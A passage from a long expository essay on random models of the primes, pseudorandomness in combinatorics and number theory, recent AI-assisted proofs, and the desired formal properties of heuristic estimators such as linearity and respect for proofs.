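Banks and colleagues built a model closer to how sieving works. For every prime p, they choose a remainder at random and delete the numbers that leave that remainder when divided by p, using the primes up to about n^0.56 to decide whether n survives. The actual primes come from a sieve that always deletes remainder 0 and stops at √n. They prove that, with probability 1, their random set satisfies a form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture with errors of about √x. It also reproduces Maier's irregularities. For the largest gap, they obtain a lower bound of 1.12 ln² x and an upper bound larger by a slowly growing factor. Deciding between them would require knowing how few numbers in an interval can survive a sieve.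 *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (2026) still lists the predictions of all three models as conjectures.

### The last digits of consecutive primes

Although Cramér's model ignores small divisors, it works well for some questions about gaps. *Small gaps between prime numbers* uses it to predict that the gap after a large prime p exceeds λ ln p with probability about e^(−λ). Patrick Gallagher showed that the same prediction follows from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, because the conjecture's corrections cancel on average. The correction factor is 0 for a difference of 1, 3 or 5, 1.32 for 2 or 4, and 2.64 for 6, and its average over a long range of differences tends to 1.

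The cancellation is not perfect, and Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, found a large effect that mathematicians had mostly overlooked. Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about equally often. One would expect the last digits of consecutive primes to be almost unrelated, so each of the 16 ordered pairs should occur about 6.25 million times among the first hundred million primes. The actual counts, in millions, are as follows.

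| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 7.43 | 7.50 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 4.44 | 7.04 | 7.50 |
| 7 | 6.37 | 6.76 | 4.44 | 7.43 |
| 9 | 7.99 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 4.62 |

Consecutive primes end in the same digit much less often than they would if the primes were random, and the same is true of their remainders on division by 3. Among the first million primes, each of the four possible pairs of remainders (1 or 2 for each prime) should occur about 250,000 times. However, the two pairs with equal remainders occur 215,873 and 216,213 times, and the two with different remainders occur 283,957 times each.

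Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan show that the bias is too large to come only from the shortest gaps, which always change the remainder. After a prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, for example, the first gap that can lead to another prime is 4, which changes the remainder to 2, and the first that preserves the remainder is 6. Gaps shorter than the divisor affect only about x/ln² x primes, and Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan predict a bias larger than this by a factor that grows like ln ln x. They obtain it by adding up the Hardy–Littlewood corrections over gaps of all lengths, which leaves a slight deficit for gaps that are multiples of the divisor.

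For division by 3, their formula for the excess of an alternating pattern over a repeating one is approximately

(x / (4 ln² x)) × ln((2π/3) ln x).

At the millionth prime, the formula gives about 50,000, while the true difference is about 68,000. The formula has the right sign and order of magnitude but omits smaller terms that matter in this range. They report a very good fit for their conjectures as a whole.

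If they are right, every combination becomes equally common in the limit, but extremely slowly. Among the first hundred million primes (up to about 2 billion), 18.5% of those ending in 1 are followed by another prime ending in 1. *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) gives counts up to 2³⁴, about 17 billion, which imply a share of 18.9%. The share should eventually approach 25%. An estimator that presumed the last digits of consecutive primes were independent would therefore get the limit right but be far off over any range anyone is likely to check.

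### Chebyshev's bias and the waves in the prime count

Cramér's model also makes the primes too irregular. Because the draws are independent, their variances add up, and the variance of the count up to x is about x/ln x. At 10⁸ this means a standard deviation of about 2,330, but the actual count differs from the integral by only 753. One such comparison proves little, but Cramér had shown in the early 1920s, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the typical error is of order √x/ln x, which is smaller than the model's by a factor of about √(ln x). János Pintz discussed this conflict in "Cramér vs. Cramér" (2007). Granville's repair doesn't resolve the conflict, since the count varies just as much in any model that selects numbers independently at this density. *A heuristic study of the distribution of primes* (2018) cites conjectures that Cramér's model overestimates the variance of the number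 of primes in an interval of length h among numbers up to N by a factor of about ln N/ln(N/h). This factor is 2 when h = √N and close to 1 for very short intervals.

Pafnuty Chebyshev had noticed a related regularity in 1853. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 seem to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Division by 3 gives a similar result. Of the first million primes, 500,170 leave remainder 2 and 499,829 leave remainder 1. A lead of 341 would be unremarkable in a million coin tosses, where the standard deviation of the difference between heads and tails is 1,000. But how long the lead lasts needs explaining. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found in the 1970s that remainder 1 first takes the lead at the prime 608,981,813,029. In as many fair coin tosses as there are primes up to that point, the chance that heads would never fall behind is only about 1 in 200,000.

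The squares of primes explain much of the shortfall in primes that leave remainder 1. The zeros of zeta and its relatives most directly control a count that includes prime powers, in which each prime contributes 1, each square of a prime 1/2, each cube 1/3, and so on. On average, this weighted count is split evenly between the two remainders. But the square of every prime except 3 leaves remainder 1, so fewer primes must leave remainder 1 to keep the balance. The expected shortfall is half the number of primes up to √x. At the millionth prime this is about 270, not far from the observed 341. At 10⁸ it is about 614, half of the 1,229 primes up to 10⁴, compared with an observed shortfall of 753.

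The waves from the zeros add to this constant bias and are of comparable size, so occasionally enough of them line up to reverse the lead. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak worked out how often this happens. They assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, under which all the relevant zeros of the Dirichlet L-functions (versions of the zeta function that separate primes by remainder) have real part 1/2. They also assumed that the positive imaginary parts of these zeros satisfy no linear relation with whole-number coefficients. Under these assumptions the waves combine, over long ranges of ln x, as if their phases were independent random angles, so one can calculate the distribution of their sum. By this calculation remainder 2 leads for 99.9% of all x, if we weight each x by 1/x. A presumption of independence, applied to the waves instead of the primes, thus explains a bias that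 looks like evidence against randomness.

The bias between consecutive primes appears more robust. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan conjecture that when primes are divided by 3 or 4, alternating patterns of remainders outnumber repeating ones for every x from 5 onwards.

### What the proofs of 2026 settle

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. The same work proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein, who had relied on that hypothesis in 1994, describes checks of both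 results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, including checks of a version that Alpöge's colleagues had cut to about 76,000 lines.

Several predictions that had depended on these hypotheses are now theorems. The number of primes up to x differs from the integral by no more than about √x, as in Cramér's model. For any fixed divisor, the primes also divide equally among the possible remainders, with errors of about the same size. Selberg's result on short intervals and Cramér's bound on the typical error now hold without an assumption.

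For the largest gaps, the improvement is modest. Cramér had shown that the Riemann hypothesis limits them to a constant times √x ln x, whereas the best unconditional bound that Banks and colleagues cite was of order x^0.525. Near 10¹⁸, √x ln x is about 40 billion, but the random models predict a largest gap of about 2,000. The proofs do remove one possible complication, because the generalized hypothesis rules out "exceptional" zeros, which have real part very close to 1. Banks and colleagues had shown that if certain L-functions had such zeros, the largest gap in their model would sometimes exceed any fixed multiple of ln² x.

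The real parts of other zeros are still in question. Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extends the method to some larger number systems, such as the one generated by √2, but does not cover number fields in general. More importantly for the random models, the November proofs determine the real parts of the zeros but not how their heights are related. Rubinstein and Sarnak's figure of 99.9% still assumes that there are no linear relations between the heights, and the conjectured variance of prime counts in intervals depends on how closely the heights are spaced.

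The proofs also do not settle the prediction about twin primes. The Riemann hypothesis is the simplest case of a strong form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, where the pattern has only one member. It describes how often x is prime, but the twin prime prediction is about how often x and x + 2 are both prime. As of early December 2026, no one has proved the twin prime conjecture or the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture for pairs.

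The closest results concern primes a bounded distance apart. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and a collaboration led by Terence Tao reduced the bound to 246 the next year. In September 2026 Su Weijie, a statistician and OpenAI researcher, lowered it to 186 with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Su said in an interview, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still far away.

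A bound of 6 would follow from the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which concerns how evenly primes and similar sequences spread over remainders, on average, for divisors up to nearly x. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is not enough, because the error it allows, about √x, is larger than the expected number of primes per remainder once the divisor exceeds √x. To get from 6 to 2, mathematicians would also have to overcome the parity barrier, which is that sieve methods alone cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. They would need another way to show that whether n + 2 has an odd or even number of prime factors is unrelated to whether n is prime. The Möbius function records this parity for numbers without repeated prime factors.

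## When can a fixed object be treated as random?

The random models of the primes gave wrong estimates when they left out some structure, such as small divisors or the oscillations from the zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians found these structures one at a time. For certain questions, however, they have a complete list of the structures that could make an estimate based on independence inaccurate. If a fixed object has none of them, the estimate is provably close to the truth. Such an object is called pseudorandom, meaning that a stated class of tests cannot distinguish it from a random one.

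### Three-term progressions

Let N be a large prime, and let A be a set containing a fraction δ of the residues modulo N. A three-term arithmetic progression consists of x, x + d and x + 2d, so there are N² of them, one for each choice of x and d. If the three terms belonged to A independently, about δ³N² progressions would lie entirely in A.

To get the exact number, we measure how closely A follows each of N waves. The Fourier coefficient of A at r is

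Â(r) = (1/N) Σ e^(−2πirx/N),

where the sum runs over the members x of A. The coefficient at 0 is δ. At any other r, it is large in absolute value only if the multiples rx crowd into one part of the circle of residues. Writing A as a sum of waves and multiplying out gives

number of progressions in A = N² × Σ Â(r)² Â(−2r),

with the sum now over all r. The term for r = 0 is δ³N², which is exactly the independence estimate. The squares |Â(r)|² add up to δ, so if no other coefficient exceeds η, the remaining terms come to at most ηδN². The estimate can therefore be badly wrong only if some coefficient other than Â(0) is at least comparable to δ².

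For a random set with δ = 0.1 and N about a million, the largest of these coefficients is typically around 0.001, which limits the error to about 10% of the estimate. The interval from 0 to N/10 has a much larger coefficient, about 0.098 at r = 1. If the two outer terms of a progression lie in this interval, the middle term does too about half the time, instead of a tenth of the time. The interval therefore contains about 0.005N² progressions, five times the estimate. The estimate can also be too high. In 1946 Felix Behrend constructed fairly dense sets with no progressions except the trivial ones with d = 0.

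We can read the formula as a heuristic estimator for which we can list every possible argument. The default estimate is the r = 0 term. In each argument, we identify one large coefficient and add its term, and the estimate is exact once it includes all N terms. At most δ/η² coefficients can exceed η, regardless of N, so only a limited number of arguments matter much.

### Four terms and the Gowers norms

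Small Fourier coefficients don't guarantee the right number of four-term progressions. Let A consist of the residues x for which x² leaves a remainder between 0 and N/10 on division by N. All its coefficients other than Â(0) are tiny, of order at most (ln N)/√N, so it has the expected number of three-term progressions. But for every x and d,

x² − 3(x + d)² + 3(x + 2d)² − (x + 3d)² = 0.

If the first three squares lie in the short interval, this identity confines the fourth to a range seven times as long. The fourth square lands in the interval with probability 8/27, or about 30%, instead of 10%. A therefore contains about 0.0003N² four-term progressions, rather than the 0.0001N² that independence predicts. The set correlates with a quadratic phase, e^(2πix²/N), which does not resemble any single wave.

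Timothy Gowers introduced a family of norms around 2000 that detect such structure. For a real-valued function f on the residues, the fourth power of the U² norm is the average of

f(x) f(x + a) f(x + b) f(x + a + b)

over all x, a and b. The U³ norm adds a third shift c, multiplies the values of f at all eight corners of the resulting cube, and takes the eighth root of the average. The U^k norm uses 2^k corners in the same way. (For complex-valued functions, we take the complex conjugate at every other corner.) To test a set A, let f equal 1 − δ on A and −δ elsewhere, so that its average is zero. If A is random, the positive and negative products nearly cancel and the norms are close to zero.

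The fourth power of the U² norm equals the sum of the fourth powers of f's Fourier coefficients, so this norm is small exactly when all the coefficients are small. The quadratic phase has a U² norm of only N^(−1/4), but its U³ norm is 1, the maximum for a function bounded by 1, because the alternating sum of x² over the corners of a cube is always zero. Gowers proved that the number of k-term progressions in A differs from δ^k N² by at most a constant times N² times the U^(k−1) norm of f. So a small U³ norm is enough to justify the independence estimate for four-term progressions.

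A large norm shows that some structure is present, and the inverse theorem identifies it. If f takes values between −1 and 1 and has a U^(s+1) norm of at least η, then its correlation with some nilsequence of degree s is at least c(η) > 0, where c(η) doesn't depend on N. We get a nilsequence by moving in regular steps through a nilmanifold, a higher-dimensional relative of the circle, and evaluating a smooth function at each step. Nilsequences of degree 1 are essentially the ordinary waves. Those of degree 2 include quadratic phases and smoothed versions of expressions such as e^(2πi·n√2·⌊n√3⌋), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Conversely, a function that correlates with a nilsequence of degree s has a large U^(s+1) norm, so these nilsequences are exactly the obstructions to a small norm.

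According to the survey *Finding arithmetic progressions in dense sets of integers* (2025), Ben Green and Terence Tao proved the U³ case in 2008, and the general case with Tamar Ziegler in 2012. For U⁴ and above, their proofs gave no explicit value for c(η). Freddie Manners obtained the first explicit value in 2018, but it was doubly exponentially small. In *Quasipolynomial bounds on the inverse theorem for the Gowers Uˢ⁺¹[N]-norm* (2024), Leng, Sah and Sawhney improved this to about exp(−(ln 1/η)^C), where C depends on s. *A quasipolynomial inverse theorem for the Uᵏ(𝔽ₚⁿ) norm in the high characteristic* (2026) proves a bound of the same type for vectors of residues modulo a prime p that is large enough compared with k. For strings of bits, the U³ bound is even polynomial. *Improved Bounds for the Freiman-Ruzsa Theorem* (2025) notes that this follows from Marton's conjecture, which Gowers,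 Green, Manners and Tao proved in 2023.

These bounds matter for Szemerédi's theorem of 1975, which states that any set containing a fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers has progressions of every length. One proof compares the number of progressions in the set with the independence estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the set contains many progressions. If not, the inverse theorem gives a structure, and the set is denser than average on some long progression related to it. We then repeat the argument on that progression, and the process eventually stops because the density can't exceed 1.

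Let r_k(N) be the size of the largest set of numbers up to N with no k-term progression. In a companion paper, Leng and colleagues used their inverse theorem to show that r_k(N) is at most about N exp(−(ln ln N)^c), with c depending on k. Xie (2026) reports in *What the Machine Invented* that an internal OpenAI model proved a much stronger bound in October 2026, namely that r_k(N) is at most a constant times N exp(−c(ln N)^ε), where c and ε are positive and depend on k. The 198-page proof uses the same inverse theorem. The new bound implies Erdős's conjecture that a set of whole numbers contains progressions of every length if the sum of its reciprocals is infinite. Behrend's sets show that no bound of a fundamentally stronger form is possible.

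### Separating structure from randomness

Most sets are neither perfectly structured nor pseudorandom. Tao (2007), in *Structure and randomness in combinatorics*, describes the general strategy of splitting an object into a structured part and a pseudorandom part, possibly with a small error. We can then compute with the structured part, neglect the pseudorandom part and bound the effect of the error.

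The proof is short for ordinary waves. Let f take values between 0 and 1, and choose thresholds η₁, η₂, η₃, …, each smaller than the last by as much as we like. Let f_i be the sum of the waves in f whose coefficients are at least η_i. The squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so f_i contains at most 1/η_i² waves.

The energy of f_i is the average of its square. Different waves are orthogonal, so energy never falls as we lower the threshold, and it never exceeds 1. It can therefore rise by more than ε² at fewer than 1/ε² steps. At the first step where it rises by no more than that, we write

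f = f_i + (f_(i+1) − f_i) + (f − f_(i+1)).

The first part is structured because it contains a limited number of waves. The second is small, with a root-mean-square size of at most ε. The third has no coefficient as large as η_(i+1), so it is pseudorandom by the U² test.

A single threshold would give only two parts, and the combined effect of the pseudorandom part could outweigh what we know about the structured part. With many thresholds, we can make the pseudorandom part negligible relative to the complexity of the structured part. The version in *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes* works for any growth function F chosen in advance. If the structured part has at most T waves, the U² norm of the pseudorandom part is at most about 1/F(T). But T can be enormous. If F is exponential, the bound on T is a tower of exponentials whose height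 grows like 1/ε².

For the higher norms, we have no fixed set of orthogonal waves to sort by size, so we start with a simple approximation and improve it in steps. Whenever the remainder has a large norm, the inverse theorem provides a nilsequence that correlates with it, and we use this nilsequence to refine the approximation. Each refinement raises the energy by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. Tao considers such energy arguments nearly universal in the subject.

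### Quasirandom graphs

In a graph with n vertices where a fraction p of the pairs of vertices are edges, a fixed graph H with v vertices and e edges would appear about p^e n^v times if the edges were independent, counting every way of placing its vertices. Fan Chung, Ronald Graham and Richard Wilson proved in 1989 that if the graph has about the predicted number of four-cycles (closed loops of four edges), which is p⁴n⁴, then it has about the predicted number of copies of every fixed H.

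Apart from negligible terms, the number of four-cycles is the sum, over all pairs of vertices, of the square of their number of common neighbours. On average, a pair has at least about p²n common neighbours. Numbers with a given average have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so a graph has at least about p⁴n⁴ four-cycles, and it can have about that many only if almost every pair has about p²n common neighbours. The number of edges between any two large groups of vertices is then about what we would expect. We can then count copies of H by replacing its edges, one at a time, with the constant p.

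A graph can have as many triangles as independence predicts and still not behave like a random graph. In one example, the vertices are divided into four equal groups labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Two vertices are joined if their labels agree only in the first digit and not joined if they agree only in the second. A fair coin toss decides every other pair. Half of all pairs are then edges, and the graph has n³/8 triangles, as independence predicts, but only because two deviations cancel. It has 9n⁴/128 four-cycles, 12.5% more than the predicted n⁴/16.

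Researchers are still working out which other counts can replace the four-cycle. *Quasirandomness from balanced and repeated subgraph counts* (2026) proves that any H with m vertices and more than one edge will do, provided that every division of the graph into m equal parts gives the right number of copies with one vertex in each part. It also disproves Janson's conjecture that it is enough to count copies with several vertices in the same part, as long as each copy uses more than one part. The forcing conjecture was that every bipartite graph containing a cycle could replace the four-cycle without any such divisions. (A graph is bipartite if we can split its vertices into two groups with no edges inside either.) The related Sidorenko conjecture was that no graph has substantially fewer copies of a bipartite H than independence predicts. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists counterexamples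 to both.

### A dense model for the primes

Szemerédi's theorem doesn't apply directly to the primes, because their density falls to zero, but in 2004 Green and Tao proved that the primes contain progressions of every length. They first removed the bias caused by small divisors by keeping only the primes that leave one particular remainder when divided by a product of small primes. They then placed these primes inside a larger set, roughly the numbers with no small prime factors. This set is also sparse, but the primes make up a positive fraction of it, and one can use sieve methods to show that it is pseudorandom in the ways the proof requires.

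The dense model theorem then replaces the primes with a weight function that has positive density among all whole numbers. In general, suppose a set R is pseudorandom and another set P contains a fraction δ of R. Then some weight function with values between 0 and 1 and average about δ is nearly indistinguishable from P, once we rescale P to allow for the sparseness of R. For the primes, this means that the difference between the weight function and the rescaled primes has a small Gowers norm. Szemerédi's theorem gives many progressions in this weight function, and the small norm guarantees that the primes have about as many after rescaling.

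Whether the theorem holds depends on which tests we use. Its usual proofs combine several tests into a majority vote, and *Comparing computational entropies below majority* (2020) shows that the theorem is false for some classes of tests that are too weak to compute majorities.

### Tests with limited computing power

Computer scientists apply the same idea to tests that are programs or circuits of limited size. Nobody has proved that even one efficiently computable function is pseudorandom for all efficient tests, and such a proof would imply P ≠ NP.

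Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved in 2009 that, given a class of tests, we can approximate any function g with values between 0 and 1 by a relatively simple function h. No test f in the class has a correlation of more than ε with the error, so |E[(g − h)f]| ≤ ε. (Machine-learning researchers call this property multiaccuracy.) The proof again uses energy. Start with h = 1/2. If some test f with values between −1 and 1 has a correlation greater than ε with g − h, replace h by h + εf, and move any values outside the range from 0 to 1 back to its ends. If the correlation is negative, subtract εf instead. Each change lowers the average of (g − h)² by at least

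2ε × ε − ε² = ε².

This average starts at 1/4 or less, so we need at most 1/(4ε²) tests, or 2,500 for ε = 0.01. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) compares the result with Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which similarly approximates any graph by a simple one. The theorem holds no matter how hard g is to compute.

Christiano and colleagues use a cryptographic function to show how far the presumption of independence can go beyond such guarantees. SHA-256 turns an input into 256 output bits. Is there a 256-bit input for which every output bit is 0? If we go through the circuit and treat the inputs to each operation as independent, essentially every intermediate value comes out uniformly random, and each output bit is 0 half the time. Presuming that the output bits are independent gives a probability of 2^(−256) that any particular input works. There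 are 2^256 inputs, and if we also presume that their outputs are independent, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 2^(−256))^(2^256) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

With inputs one byte longer, we would expect 256 solutions, and the chance of finding none would be only e^(−256).

Computational pseudorandomness can't justify the figure of 63%. Suppose we alter SHA-256 so that whenever all its output bits would be 0, the last becomes 1. If SHA-256 passes every efficient test, so does the altered function, since a test could only distinguish the two by trying one of the handful of inputs, among 2^256, on which they differ. Yet the altered function never outputs all zeros, and pointing out the extra step in its circuit would be a good argument for reducing the estimate to 0. Similarly, an argument that SHA-256 never gives two 256-bit inputs the same output would raise the estimate to 1, because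 every possible output would then occur exactly once.

### Möbius randomness

The Möbius function μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, −1 if it has an odd number, and 0 if any prime factor is repeated. The Liouville function λ(n) differs only in counting repeated factors, so it is never 0. Results about either function usually carry over to the other.

When mathematicians say that these functions behave randomly, they often mean only on tests that don't exploit multiplication. A test that does exploit it can show that the values aren't independent. For example, doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(n)λ(2n) is always −1, whereas the product would average 0 for independent coin tosses.

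The simplest test is the sum of μ(n) up to x. As Lichtman (2026) notes in *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture*, the prime number theorem is equivalent to the statement that this sum, divided by x, tends to 0. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the sum being at most about √x, as it would be for coin tosses. In 1965 Sarvadaman Chowla proposed a test of independence between nearby numbers. His conjecture is that, for any distinct shifts h₁, ..., h_k, the average of

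μ(n + h₁) μ(n + h₂) ... μ(n + h_k)

tends to 0. Mathematicians have also studied an easier, logarithmic version, which gives each n a weight of 1/n.

| Number of shifts | Ordinary average | Logarithmic average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved (prime number theorem) | Proved |
| 2 | Proved (OpenAI, 2026) | Proved (Tao) |
| 3, 5, 7, ... | Open | Proved (Tao and Teräväinen) |
| 4, 6, 8, ... | Open | Open |

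In 2015 Kaisa Matomäki, Maksym Radziwiłł and Tao also proved the ordinary version on average over the shifts. The OpenAI result applies to λ at any two fixed linear expressions, a₁n + b₁ and a₂n + b₂, unless one is a multiple of the other, as with n and 2n.

Divisibility by many different primes is exactly independent only over ranges far longer than the one in question, a familiar difficulty in studying the primes. Xie describes a step in the proof that overcomes it by expressing each event needed as a circuit with a fixed number of layers. A theorem of Mark Braverman shows that such circuits, if they aren't too large, can't distinguish fully independent bits from bits that are independent only in fairly small groups. The proof can therefore treat the remainders as independent with negligible error. Xie found no earlier use of Braverman's theorem in number theory.

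The proved cancellation is still far weaker than for coin tosses. OpenAI's bound on the two-shift sum up to X is a constant times X/(ln X)^c, and Lichtman puts the best c that method can give at about 10⁻⁵. At X = 10¹⁰⁰, the denominator is then only about 1.00005. Lichtman's own bound allows any c below 1, so the denominator can be nearly 230. For coin tosses, we would expect a sum of size around 10⁵⁰, which is X divided by about 10⁵⁰.

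Lü, Wang and Wu showed that the average of μ(p + 2) over primes p tends to 0, so knowing that p is prime gives no lasting bias towards an odd or even number of prime factors in p + 2. Lichtman also proved that the sum of μ(p + 2) over primes up to X is at most about π(X)/√(ln X), where π(X) is the number of primes up to X. The expected number of twin primes is smaller, of order π(X)/ln X, so this bound is too weak to detect them. *On the Hardy–Littlewood–Chowla conjecture* (2026) describes a general conjecture about products that combine several Möbius factors with several primality conditions, and notes that little is known about it.

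Peter Sarnak conjectured that μ has no correlation, in the limit, with any deterministic sequence, meaning one that comes from a dynamical system with zero topological entropy. In such a system, the number of distinguishable histories grows more slowly than exponentially. *Operator ergodic theorems with Möbius "weights"* (2026) points out that Chowla's conjecture implies Sarnak's. Green and Tao proved Sarnak's conjecture for nilsequences. Their result and the inverse theorem for the Gowers norms together prove the Hardy–Littlewood predictions for many patterns of primes, including progressions of four or more terms. The method works for patterns in which no member determines another. It doesn't work for twin primes, because x determines x + 2 and the Gowers norms then give no control.

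### Why a general estimator has no such list

In each of these settings, which structures count as obstructions depends on the question. Waves are the only obstructions for three-term progressions, four-term progressions add quadratic structure, and neither list is enough for twin primes. A heuristic estimator, however, has to accept any expression, including circuits whose gates might be related in ways nobody has studied.

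The theorem of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan comes closest to being general, because it applies to all circuits up to a given size. It shows that a limited number of tests can account for everything these circuits can detect, but it doesn't give an efficient way to find those tests. A computer can check a set of residues by calculating all N Fourier coefficients in roughly N ln N steps and confirming that none is large. For a circuit, however, we know of no efficient method for searching through all possible tests, and much of cryptography depends on no such method existing.

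Christiano and colleagues contrast a heuristic estimate, which reflects the structure noticed so far, with a proof, which has to rule out every other correlation. In the theory of arithmetic progressions, a bound on a Gowers norm rules them all out at once. A general estimator has to presume that any remaining correlations don't matter, so a later argument could overturn its estimates. It is therefore much harder to know when to stop looking for further arguments than it is with progressions.

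But the estimator doesn't have to find the missing structure itself. Suppose someone obfuscates the altered version of SHA-256 so nobody can see the step that prevents an all-zero output. An estimator given only the circuit would presumably still return about 63%. If the person who made the change then gave it an explanation of how the circuit works, a good estimator should return 0, even if no one else could have found that explanation.

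## Which properties should a heuristic estimator have?

We have no complete list of obstructions for a general estimator, so we cannot require its estimates to always be close to the truth. But we can require them to be consistent with one another, with known proofs and with the arguments supplied. According to ARC, stating these requirements formally lets researchers ask whether an efficient algorithm with certain properties exists, and try to prove the answer. Otherwise they can only ask what a reasonable estimator would do in some situation, which is vague and subjective.

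In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed six properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator that had them all. Four have formal statements: correct constants, linearity, respect for proofs, and invariance to repetition and order. The other two, indifference to irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence, remain informal.

### Constants and linearity

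A heuristic estimate should behave like an expected value. If c is a constant, then G(c | Π) = c for every set of arguments Π. For constants a and b and expressions X and Y,

G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π).

Expected values obey this rule even when X and Y are related, so an estimator can handle sums without presuming that X and Y are independent. Products are harder because the expected value of XY may not equal the product of the expected values if they are related.

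The midpoint rule, which returns the number halfway between the best proven bounds, breaks both requirements. It returns 0 for any expression it has no proof about, even the constant 5. It also isn't linear. Suppose again that nobody can prove anything about two bits A and B. The best provable bounds on each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are 0 and 1, so the rule estimates each at 1/2. Linearity would then require an estimate of 2 for their sum, but simple algebra proves that the sum is 1, so the rule returns 1.

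Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adapts linearity to circuits. Fixing one input bit of a circuit at 0 or at 1 produces two smaller circuits, and the estimate for the original must be the average of the estimates for these two. The gate-by-gate procedure fails this test on the circuit (z1 AND z2) AND (z1 AND z3). It estimates 1/16 for the whole circuit, but its estimates for the smaller circuits are 0 when z1 is fixed at 0 and 1/4 when z1 is fixed at 1, which average to 1/8.

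If we keep fixing bits until none are left, we find that a linear estimator's value for a circuit must equal the average of its estimates for all 2^n individual inputs. An estimator that got every individual input right would therefore get the probability exactly right. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can compute this probability exactly for all circuits, so an efficient linear estimator must sometimes be wrong about an input that it could easily have checked. Neyman accepts this because the estimator has to incorporate the arguments it receives, not make the best estimate it can. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an estimator must return 2 for the constant 2 but need not return 4 for the expression 2 · 2.

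### Respect for proofs

Heuristic arguments should be at least as expressive as proofs. Formally, any proof that Y ≥ 0 must be convertible into an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 for every set Π that contains π. Once π is included, no further argument can push the estimate below zero. The strength of the requirement depends on the proof system, and Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to respect as many proofs as possible.

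Together with linearity, this property also covers proofs of upper bounds and equalities. A proof that Y ≤ h is also a proof that h − Y ≥ 0, so the estimate of Y cannot exceed h. A proof that X = Y is also a proof that X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0, so the two estimates must be equal.

Neyman's version for circuits covers any proven linear inequality between the probabilities of several circuits, and it requires an efficient method for turning the proof into an argument. The midpoint rule fails here as well, since it gives estimates adding up to 2 for four products that provably add up to 1. The version is restricted to linear inequalities because a sensible estimate can violate some other constraints. For example, if a proof shows that a probability is either below 1/3 or above 2/3, and we don't know which, 1/2 is still a sensible estimate even though the proof rules it out. This can't happen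 with a linear inequality, or any other convex constraint, because if every possible set of values satisfies it, so does their average.

An estimator can be good on average and still break this requirement. Neyman considers logical formulas made of clauses, such as (z1 OR NOT z2 OR z3), joined by AND. To estimate how often a formula is true, the method starts with the average over a family containing that formula and all others that differ from it only in where NOT appears. For each variable, it then averages over the formulas in the family with the same NOTs on that variable, and adds that average minus the starting estimate. No other linear combination of these averages has a smaller mean squared error. On 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, the estimates explained 78% of the variance in the true probabilities.

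Now apply the method to a formula with one-variable clauses:

z1 AND (NOT z1) AND z2 AND (NOT z2).

The starting estimate is 1/16. The clauses on z1 alone make the formula impossible to satisfy, which lowers the estimate by 1/16. The clauses on z2 also make it impossible to satisfy, which lowers the estimate by another 1/16 and gives a probability of −1/16. Minimising squared error does not prevent this, because if the true probability is 0.1, an estimate of −0.2 is no worse than one of 0.4. Further comparisons can correct the estimates for individual formulas, but the method has no general way to use a proof that probabilities are never negative.

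Respect for proofs constrains an estimate only when the estimator has received a proof. Neyman therefore also considers 0–1 boundedness, which requires every estimate of a probability to lie between 0 and 1, even when the estimator has received no arguments.

### Repetition, order and irrelevant arguments

An estimate should depend only on which arguments the estimator has received, not on their order or how many times each appears. An estimator that always follows the most recent argument breaks this rule, as does one that averages the values its arguments suggest. Given one argument for 1/16 and one for 1/8, the averaging estimator returns 3/32, but if someone repeats the second argument, it returns 5/48. An estimator that always follows the longest argument satisfies the rule but is no more sensible, since it would ignore a proof in favor of any longer argument.

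An argument with no bearing on Y should also leave the estimate of Y unchanged. Neyman found an efficient algorithm that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but Christiano and colleagues note that uninformative arguments change its estimates.

"No bearing" is hard to define. An argument that z1 always equals z5 is irrelevant to a circuit that appears to use only z1, until another argument shows that the circuit also depends on z5. Relevance also depends on whether the estimator reasons deductively or inductively, since only an inductive estimator would use a thousand calculated values of a function to revise its estimates of the remaining values. Christiano and colleagues note that the size of this revision depends on how the inputs were chosen, whereas a deductive estimator's update depends only on how far each calculated value differs from its previous estimate.

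### The presumption of independence

If the arguments in Π give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then

G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

The midpoint rule violates the presumption of independence by estimating AB at 1/2 instead of 1/4. The equation is precise, but nobody has defined what counts as a reason to think that two quantities are related, so the condition for applying it is vague.

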